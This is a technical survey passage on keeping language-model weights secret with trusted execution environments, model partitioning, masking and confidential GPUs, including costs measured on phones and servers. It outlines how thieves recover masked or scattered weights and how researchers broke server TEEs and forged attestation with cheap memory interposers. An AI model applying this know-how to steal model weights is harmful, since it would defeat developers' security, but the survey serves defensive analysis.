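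When the model generates text one token at a time, the layer's input and output total only 33 kilobytes, but the two switches still take 0.2 milliseconds. The NPU also helps much less, speeding up generation only 1.3 times in the TZ-LLM tests, so offloading can save at most 23% of the CPU's time. With these figures, the partition breaks even only if the CPU needs about a millisecond for the layer, or half a second per token for the whole model. A partition on a phone may therefore shorten the wait for the first word without speeding up the rest of the answer. Partitioning should help more with a desktop graphics card, which has much faster memory than a phone.

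### Measured costs of masking

Zhou and colleagues timed one block of BERT under ArrowCloak, with an SGX-style enclave as the TEE and an ordinary GPU as the accelerator.

| Phase | Self-attention | Feed-forward | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 24.2 ms | 42.4 ms | 66.5 ms | 7% |
| GPU computation | 5.5 ms | 0.6 ms | 6.1 ms | 0.7% |
| Transfer | 251.0 ms | 138.6 ms | 389.6 ms | 42% |
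| Recovery | 313.9 ms | 146.6 ms | 460.6 ms | 50% |
| Total | 594.6 ms | 328.2 ms | 922.8 ms | |

BERT has 12 such blocks, so one pass through the network would take about 11 seconds. An infinitely fast GPU would shorten that by less than a tenth of a second.

Much of this time comes from how the researchers built the prototype. The TEE's side runs in Python inside Occlum, software that lets ordinary programs run in an enclave. It exchanges data with the GPU through sockets, which programs normally use to send messages over a network. If the feed-forward half sends 32-bit numbers, about 24 megabytes cross the boundary at roughly 170 megabytes per second, a sixth of the rate assumed in the example above. Combining all four basic masks took 856 milliseconds, less than ArrowCloak, although it includes one more kind of mask, so differences of this size between schemes mean little.

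The prototype may even be slower than an unpartitioned network. A BERT block needs about 6.3 billion multiplications for the 768 tokens used in the test. The CPU in Wu and colleagues' test would finish them in about 0.2 seconds, although it used 8-bit weights, which are quicker to process.

Wang and colleagues reported a better result for their ArrowCloak design. On a real SGX device, its total overhead was 2.83 times lower than running the whole model in the enclave. This saving is useful but much smaller than the reduction in the TEE's multiplications, which is a factor of thousands for a 4,096-wide layer. TEESlice, which has no weight masks to remove, achieved a larger saving of six to eight times on ResNet18.

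*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated the time spent on masking from the rest of a partition's overhead. It simulated ShadowNet on a Rockchip RK3588S, a phone-class chip with an NPU, using the small image classifier MobileNetV1. The partitioned model took about 4.4 times as long as the unprotected one, but only about 1.5 times as long without masking, so masking and unmasking accounted for roughly two-thirds of its running time. The simulation left out the time for passing messages between the secure and normal worlds, so a real system would probably be slower.

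### How much fits in secure memory

The table compares the memory of several TEEs with the size of the largest weight matrix in one block of each of three language models. The matrix sizes are based on one byte per weight, as in the 8-bit models common on phones, and a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes.

| TEE | Secure memory | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters (13 MB) | Llama 3, 8 billion (56 MB) | Llama 3, 70 billion (224 MB) |
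|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone, typical range given by Moon and colleagues | 10–32 MB | Usually fits | Too large | Too large |
| TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi 3B | 30 MB by default, 250 MB at most in tests | Fits | Fits if enlarged | Barely fits if enlarged |
| SGX, early desktop chips | 128 MB | Fits | Fits | Too large |
| SGX or TDX, recent servers | Many gigabytes | Fits | Fits | Fits |

A whole block of the 8-billion-parameter model takes 208 megabytes. Even adapters can be too large for a typical TrustZone system, because rank-8 adapters on all 224 of that model's matrices would take 40 megabytes in 16-bit form. This is another reason to shield only some of the adapters, as Wang and colleagues do in AegisGuard.

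When a program needs more protected memory than the TEE has, the system can encrypt some of the program's data, move it to ordinary memory or storage, and bring it back later. This *paging* works well for programs that keep returning to a small part of their data. But most language models use every weight once per token, in the same order, so by the time the model needs a layer again, later layers have usually replaced it in protected memory.

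Wang and colleagues found that reading the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from flash storage took 4.1 seconds and decrypting them took 0.9 seconds. A TEE that repeated both steps for every token would take about five seconds per token before doing any arithmetic. Keeping the encrypted weights in ordinary memory would avoid most of the reading time but not the decryption. Paging slows prompt processing much less, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and needs each layer only once.

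Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, tested a simple form of this on a Raspberry Pi 3B running OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone's secure world. They trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, keeping only one or two layers in the TEE at a time and the rest in encrypted storage.

| Setup, in batches of 100 images | Training time | Average memory | Peak memory |
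|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | 352 s | – | – |
| Whole network in TEE | 400 s | 2.69 MB | 3.25 MB |
| Two layers at a time | 8,410 s | 2.00 MB | 4.51 MB |
| One layer at a time | 5,972 s | 1.67 MB | 4.51 MB |

The trusted execution environment (TEE) alone added 13% to the training time, while loading layers separately made training 15 to 21 times slower. With batches of 50, training was over 30 times slower in the worst case. Peak memory rose because each transfer needed a buffer at least as large as the layer. Loading two layers was slower than loading one only because the program made unnecessary swaps.

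These figures overstate the overhead for a model that only answers requests. Training changes the weights, so the program had to write each layer back to storage, and writing was much slower than reading. The network also had only about 52,500 weights, so it did little arithmetic relative to the time spent swapping layers. The study used no accelerator, so it measures the overhead of fitting a model into a small TEE rather than splitting one between a TEE and a GPU.

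A phone could reserve enough secure memory for the whole model, but other apps would then lose that memory. When Wu and colleagues reserved 8 of a board's 16 gigabytes, the throughput of a database running alongside the model fell from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second.

### The cost of long texts

A language model stores keys and values for every token it has read so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model needed 64 megabytes for a 512-token prompt, or 128 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 8,192 tokens take up 1 gigabyte and 131,072 tokens take up 16 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights. A TEE with 32 megabytes could store keys and values for only 256 tokens, even if it held nothing else. Most partitions therefore have to leave this data with the accelerator, or encrypt it and move it in and out of the TEE.

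Long texts can also multiply the traffic between the TEE and the accelerator. Zhou and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the accelerator multiplies tokens with one another and the TEE computes softmax, so every attention score must enter and leave the TEE. BERT has 12 attention heads, so 768 tokens produce about 7.1 million scores per block, 12 times as many numbers as the block's input. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 heads, so 4,096 tokens produce up to 537 million scores per block, or about a gigabyte in 16-bit form in each direction. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores. TransLinkGuard avoids these transfers by running attention entirely on the accelerator, but the attacker then sees the queries, keys and values in their normal order.

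### Running the whole model with a protected accelerator

Three recent systems let the TEE use an NPU built into a phone-class chip, so the whole model stays protected and there are no masks to remove.

**ASGARD** runs the model in a protected virtual machine that directly controls the NPU. A small trusted hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, stops the phone's main operating system from reading the model's memory or using the NPU while the virtual machine is using it. Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on an existing Android hypervisor and added about 2,000 lines of code to control the NPU's access to memory.

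The main operating system still receives the NPU's interrupts, the signals it sends when it finishes a task or needs the CPU. Each interrupt forces the processor to leave the protected machine and return. A small text-generating network caused 38 of these exits per inference and ran 33.9% slower than without protection. Moon and colleagues then grouped together the operations that the NPU couldn't perform, which reduced the exits to 20 and the slowdown to 3.3%. A partition that switches into the TEE at every layer has the same kind of overhead, but can't group its switches as freely.

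**TZ-LLM** keeps the whole language model in TrustZone but takes memory from the normal world only when a request arrives. Preparing an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from scratch takes 11.6 seconds, including 4.2 seconds to clear a large enough contiguous block of memory. Because the order of the layers is known in advance, TZ-LLM prepares later layers while the processor computes earlier ones. It can also keep the first few layers in secure memory between requests. The normal world's driver still schedules the NPU, while a secure-world driver of about 1,000 lines handles the protected tasks.

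**FlexServe** also runs the model in TrustZone, but a small hypervisor protects its memory page by page, so the memory doesn't have to be contiguous. Wu and colleagues could allocate 8 gigabytes in 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44 with half of the board's memory in use. Wang and colleagues had rejected this approach for TZ-LLM, partly because the extra address translation slowed ordinary apps by 2% on average and nearly 10% in the worst case. FlexServe reduces this slowdown by switching the translation off when no protected model is running.

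The table gives the main results, all from chips or boards with similar Rockchip NPUs. For the two language-model systems, it compares the time until the first token appears.

| System and models | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASGARD, MobileNetV1 | Unprotected model on the NPU | 2.01% slower |
| ASGARD, MobileNetV1 | Simulated ShadowNet partition | 4.3 times as fast |
| TZ-LLM, 1.1 to 8 billion parameters | Whole model in TrustZone on the CPU, reloaded for each request | 76% to 91% less time |
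| TZ-LLM | Unprotected, loaded from flash storage | 5% to 28% more time |
| TZ-LLM | Unprotected, already in memory | 8% to 21% overhead on two benchmarks, 2.5 to 3.7 times on a third with short prompts |
| FlexServe, up to 8 billion parameters | Whole model in TrustZone on the CPU | 10.05 times as fast on average |
| FlexServe | The same, with the NPU and overlapping steps | 2.44 times as fast on average |

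The large speedups are measured against simple designs that few firms would ship. TZ-LLM's overhead of 5% to 28% is more informative, because an unprotected app would often have to load its model from storage too. Once a model was loaded, protection slowed text generation only slightly compared with unprotected models, by 1.3% to 4.9% with TZ-LLM and 0.6% to 6.3% with FlexServe.

### Where a partition may still be needed

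These systems greatly weaken the case for partitioning on phones that can run them. They add less delay than the simulated ShadowNet did, don't require the firm to retrain its model, and expose no masked weights that an attacker could compare with a public model. But none of the three research groups tested a language model with masked weights alongside its own system, so the only direct comparison with a partition used one small image classifier.

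The main obstacle is access to the phone's system software. Third-party developers have limited access to TrustZone, according to Zhang, Hu and colleagues in *Complementing Confidential Computing Environment for Applications on Arm CCA*. The phone's manufacturer has to sign the program that runs the model in FlexServe, and would also have to install the hypervisor or driver changes that all three systems need. The insurance firm can't add these through an app store. A TrustZone partition also needs a program in the secure world, but it requires fewer changes to the rest of the phone.

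ASGARD also needs hardware that limits which memory the NPU can reach, and a way to reset the NPU between users. Confidential virtual machines would be a more standard solution, but Wang and colleagues note that mobile devices don't yet have the hardware for them. TZ-LLM is less efficient for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, because it loads all the weights in advance.

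Partitioning is still most clearly useful on desktop computers and small servers with separate graphics cards. The three systems above rely on an NPU built into the same chip as the processor, and Zhou and colleagues point out that many ordinary devices lack a GPU with its own protection, which the newest data-centre cards have.

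## Whether partitioning can protect large models and frontier weights

Nearly all the experiments so far protect a private fine-tune of a public model, like the insurance firm's. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, would instead be protecting its base model. That model costs far more to train than any fine-tune, and nobody outside the company has seen its weights.

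The safest partitioned design trains a small private part on top of a public model. This can't protect a frontier model's weights, because the base model is itself the secret. The developer has to hide some layers, mask the weights or keep part of the model on a server, and each of these leaves secret weights on hardware the attacker controls.

### Attacks with and without a public reference

A secret base model does have one advantage, which is that several attacks need a public relative to compare it with.

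| Attack | What it relies on | Effect on a base model that was never public |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute-model attack | Public layers to fill the gaps | The attacker has to train the hidden layers from random values |
| ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio | Directions of public columns | Nothing to match against |
| Collapse | Several masked recordings, then public columns | The early stages work, the last one doesn't |
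| Solving for a hidden layer | Its inputs and outputs | Unchanged |
| Removing stored noise | Repeated combinations of the same vectors | Unchanged |

The best evidence for the second row is that ArrowRevelio failed when Liu and colleagues gave it an unrelated GPT-2. Collapse would get further, because its early stages would still remove the low-rank masks, but the private columns would be left in an unknown order and at unknown lengths. An attacker might then work out the order from the data crossing the boundary, though nobody has tested this.

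The last two attacks use only linear algebra, so keeping the base model secret doesn't hinder them. Saini and colleagues removed stored noise from a simulated layer the same size as the layers in a 405-billion-parameter model.

The SOLID experiments come closest to the frontier case. In them, hiding two early layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked as well as hiding the whole model, but the attacker trained only on the model's answers to 51,000 prompts. An attacker who holds the other 78 layers could instead train the missing two to predict ordinary text. This needs no answers from the original model, and such text is available in almost unlimited amounts.

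This would take little computation by the standards of a rival developer. Training only the first two layers takes about two-thirds as much computation per token as training the whole network, because the error signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so a repair that used a billion tokens would take about 1/3,000 of the original computation. Whether a billion tokens would be enough is unknown. Still, frontier weights attract thieves with larger budgets than SOLID's result covers.

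### When a relative leaks or comes out

The advantage of having no public reference ends if one appears. A developer might publish an older model, or someone might leak a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training).

A model would help the attacker only if it shared training history with the target. In the ArrowMatch tests, fine-tuning changed the columns' directions so little that a later version could drift much further and still be easy to match. A model trained from fresh random values would have columns in unrelated directions, even with an identical architecture. A leak therefore endangers every later model that the developer trains from the same base, but probably not a next generation trained from scratch.

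A device owner can also save the masked weights and wait. The developer can change the masks in the next update, but can't recall copies that attackers have already made. If a related model becomes public two years later, attackers can use it to unmask those copies. Masking therefore protects the weights only if every related model stays secret for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

### What a thief could build without stealing

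Strong open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, reduce what a partition can protect. The tests of SOLID and CoreGuard compared the attacker with someone who started from untrained weights. A real thief would start from the best open model and train it on the victim model's answers.

Suppose a secret model scores 80% on a test, and the best open model scores 70%, or 74% after training on the secret model's answers. Keeping the weights perfectly secret then protects a lead of six percentage points. Researchers who instead compared the secret model with an untrained network that scored 5% would conclude that the defence protects 75 points.

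The smaller gap can still matter a great deal. For a company selling a chatbot, a six-point lead may last only months, and a partition has to protect the weights only until rivals catch up. A government worried about one dangerous ability, such as help with designing weapons, would care whether the open model has that ability at all. If it doesn't, the average score is a poor measure of the harm a theft could do.

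Neither partitioning nor any other way of hiding weights stops an attacker from training another model on the original's answers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, includes the theft of proprietary weights through a public interface. Carlini and colleagues' attack on commercial models recovered only the last layer, but a thief who wants a model's abilities doesn't need its exact weights. The relevant defences are query limits and account monitoring, which a developer can apply more easily on its own servers than inside an app.

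### Confidential GPUs in data centres

In a data centre, running the whole model inside protected hardware is simpler than splitting it. A confidential virtual machine on the server's processor works with a GPU started in a protected mode, and the two encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU releases its session keys only after both have passed attestation. Because the whole model runs inside this protected environment, an attacker sees no intermediate data and has no masked weights to analyse.

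Chrapek and colleagues found that this reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100 by 4 to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Two companies that work on confidential computing have since tested the newer Blackwell generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers the B200, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers the B300.

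| GPU | Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Language-model inference | 4–8% |
| B200 | Inference with tuned software | 1–3% |
| B200 | Inference with standard software | 30–40% |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| B300 | Inference, several configurations | 13–27% |

The arithmetic itself hardly slows down. Matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from moving commands and data between processor and GPU, the same kind of step that dominates the running time of partitioned models. In a synthetic test on the B200, generating one token took 181 separate commands, and protection made it 2.41 times slower. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the commands as a single package that the GPU could replay, the slowdown shrank to 4%. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one B300 test by changing a single setting. (They ran most of their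 headline tests only once, so small differences between their figures mean little.)

A partitioned model can't package its commands in this way, because the TEE has to handle the data between layers. TEESlice on ResNet18 was four to six times slower than an unprotected GPU. Where a confidential GPU is available, partitioning is therefore much slower than using it and exposes more.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. A cluster is only as well protected as its least protected machine, and the encryption doesn't extend to the ordinary network between racks. On the B300, a customer also can't verify the software that controls the connections between GPUs, which Yin and Wang consider a remaining gap for production use. The scheme doesn't cover consumer graphics cards or many other companies' accelerators.

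The weights are also unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Using access controls to stop other software from reading them lets the GPU compute at nearly full speed, but an attacker who bypasses those controls with hardware probes could read the weights directly.

### Scattering weights in GPU memory

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, try to make such a raw copy hard to use. Serving software normally puts a model's weights in long, continuous stretches of GPU memory, in the order of the layers. A thief who copies the memory can therefore work out where each matrix begins and ends. CloakLM breaks up this arrangement in three ways:

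- It fills idle capacity on the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying memory over that link.
- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in pages of 2 megabytes, and can reshuffle them while the model runs.

The GPU keeps a table of where each page is, so the model runs as usual. In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, text generation was not measurably slower, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. Copying 48 gigabytes over the link took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

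To test CloakLM's scattering, Jain and colleagues copied a GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of its pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. They also emulated an attacker listening on the link, but only against a small, two-category image classifier.

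This is permutation locking with larger pieces, and it has the same weakness. A 2-megabyte page holds about a million 16-bit weights in their original order. An 8-billion-parameter model fills roughly 7,600 pages, so an attacker with a related public model would need about 58 million comparisons to find where each page belongs, which is a small job for a computer. The attacker in Jain and colleagues' test guessed at arrangements instead of comparing pages this way, even though the tested models are public. If the base model were secret, the attacker would need other clues, such as statistical patterns that pages from the same matrix might share, but nobody has reported whether those would be enough.

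CloakLM also assumes that the operating system and drivers on the serving machine are trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can read the table of pages. Its designers present it as a way to make theft harder when added to confidential computing, not as a guarantee of secrecy. It would not protect a model on the insurance firm's phone, because the suspected thief controls the operating system there.

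### Breaking the trusted hardware

Every design so far relies on a working TEE. Since 2025, researchers have broken the main server TEEs several times, often with cheap equipment.

Some of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. *Battering RAM* (2025) works on older DDR4 memory, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. The *TEE.fail* researchers built their equipment for under $1,000 and extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a statement that a program is running in a genuine TEE when it isn't. The researchers also passed Nvidia's check for confidential GPUs while running the workload without any protection.

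Both attacks exploit the way server TEEs encrypt memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repeats. The desktop version of SGX resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The larger memory has room for large language models, but its encryption is weaker.

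*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only $159 in parts. An interposer makes the memory silently ignore some writes, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, this let the researchers read another virtual machine's memory and forge the record that a machine uses to prove which software it started. A stricter TDX setting would block the memory reads but not the forgery.

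In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious cloud operator could use software alone to read the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX, or forge their attestation. *SKYFALL* leaks data from the same kind of virtual machine through the processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with updates,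 but an update can't recover weights that have already leaked.

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of ordinary phones and laptops don't need to worry about DDRop. This should give the insurance firm little reassurance, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory.

### What a thief gets from a broken TEE

The size of the secret in the TEE affects how easily a thief can take it.

| What the TEE holds | What the thief has to extract | What the thief then has |
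|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Every weight, or the key that decrypts the model file | The whole model |
| Selected layers | The hidden layers | The whole model, since the rest was already exposed |
| A permutation or mask | A small key | The whole model |
| Private adapters on a public model | The adapters | The whole fine-tuned model |

For a 4,096-wide model, CoreGuard's permutation takes up about 6 kilobytes. A thief who reads it can unlock all 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-parameter model, because the shuffled weights are already in ordinary memory. An interposer that only watches encrypted values would probably struggle to read billions of trained weights, but TEE.fail shows that such a device can extract a key.

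Forged attestation removes even this difference. If the firm's server sends the decryption key to any machine that passes the check, a thief with a forged statement can ask for it, whether the server sends a mask or the full model. A split such as SLIP avoids this problem because the hidden part stays on the developer's own server and never reaches the device.

A thief can therefore steal a partitioned model either by breaking the TEE or by rebuilding the hidden part from what is exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that the TEE has a 10% chance of failing over the life of the product and the mask independently has a 20% chance. The chance of theft is then 28%, compared with 10% if the whole model ran in the same TEE. A developer would accept the higher risk only if running the whole model in the TEE were too slow.

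Combining the two protections instead lowers the risk of theft if the thief has to defeat both. If masked weights were kept inside a confidential GPU and the key was held elsewhere, the weights would be stolen only if both protections failed, which at the same odds would happen 2% of the time. This is the strongest argument for partitioning as one layer of defence among several. However, the 2% figure assumes that the failures are independent, and a thief with forged attestation might obtain the masked weights and the key together.

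### The attackers frontier developers plan for

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professional criminals acting opportunistically, and level 3 covers organised cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the intelligence services of leading states, and level 5 covers those services' top-priority operations.

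Developers have not claimed to stop every kind of attacker. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, set a security standard for its more capable models that covered criminal groups and corporate spies but not state programmes aimed specifically at the company.

The usual attacker in the partitioning literature is much weaker than a state and has a public model, a few hundred queries and some linear algebra. Such attackers have still defeated most of the masks that researchers have tested properly. No experiment has tested a mask against a team of specialists with months to work on one valuable model, or with the computing power to retrain large parts of it. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that partitioning protects models at levels 4 and 5, and they suggest that masks derived from a public model fail well below those levels.

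Physical attacks on TEEs require some skill and access to the machine, but a hobbyist could obtain the equipment. In a guarded data centre, access is the main obstacle, and *TEE Anchor* notes that such sites resist these attacks better. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue staff, tampering during delivery, and government compulsion as ways to gain access. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers verify a machine's location or accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings.

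Partitioning is more realistic where the developer already trusts the facilities that host its model but wants to limit what any one intruder can take. The developer could keep a few early layers in its own data centre and rent GPUs elsewhere for the rest. Someone who broke into the rented site would get only an incomplete model, and would need time, computing power and expertise to repair it. STIP's three-month trial with a 70-billion-parameter model shows that at least one kind of split can run at that scale without a large delay.

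Frontier weights on a customer's own premises are much harder to defend. The customer has unlimited physical access, which Intel and AMD exclude from the threats their secure hardware is designed to resist, and a partition would place most of the weights outside that hardware altogether. A developer that must prevent theft of its base model would do better to keep the weights in buildings it trusts and let customers use the model over a network.
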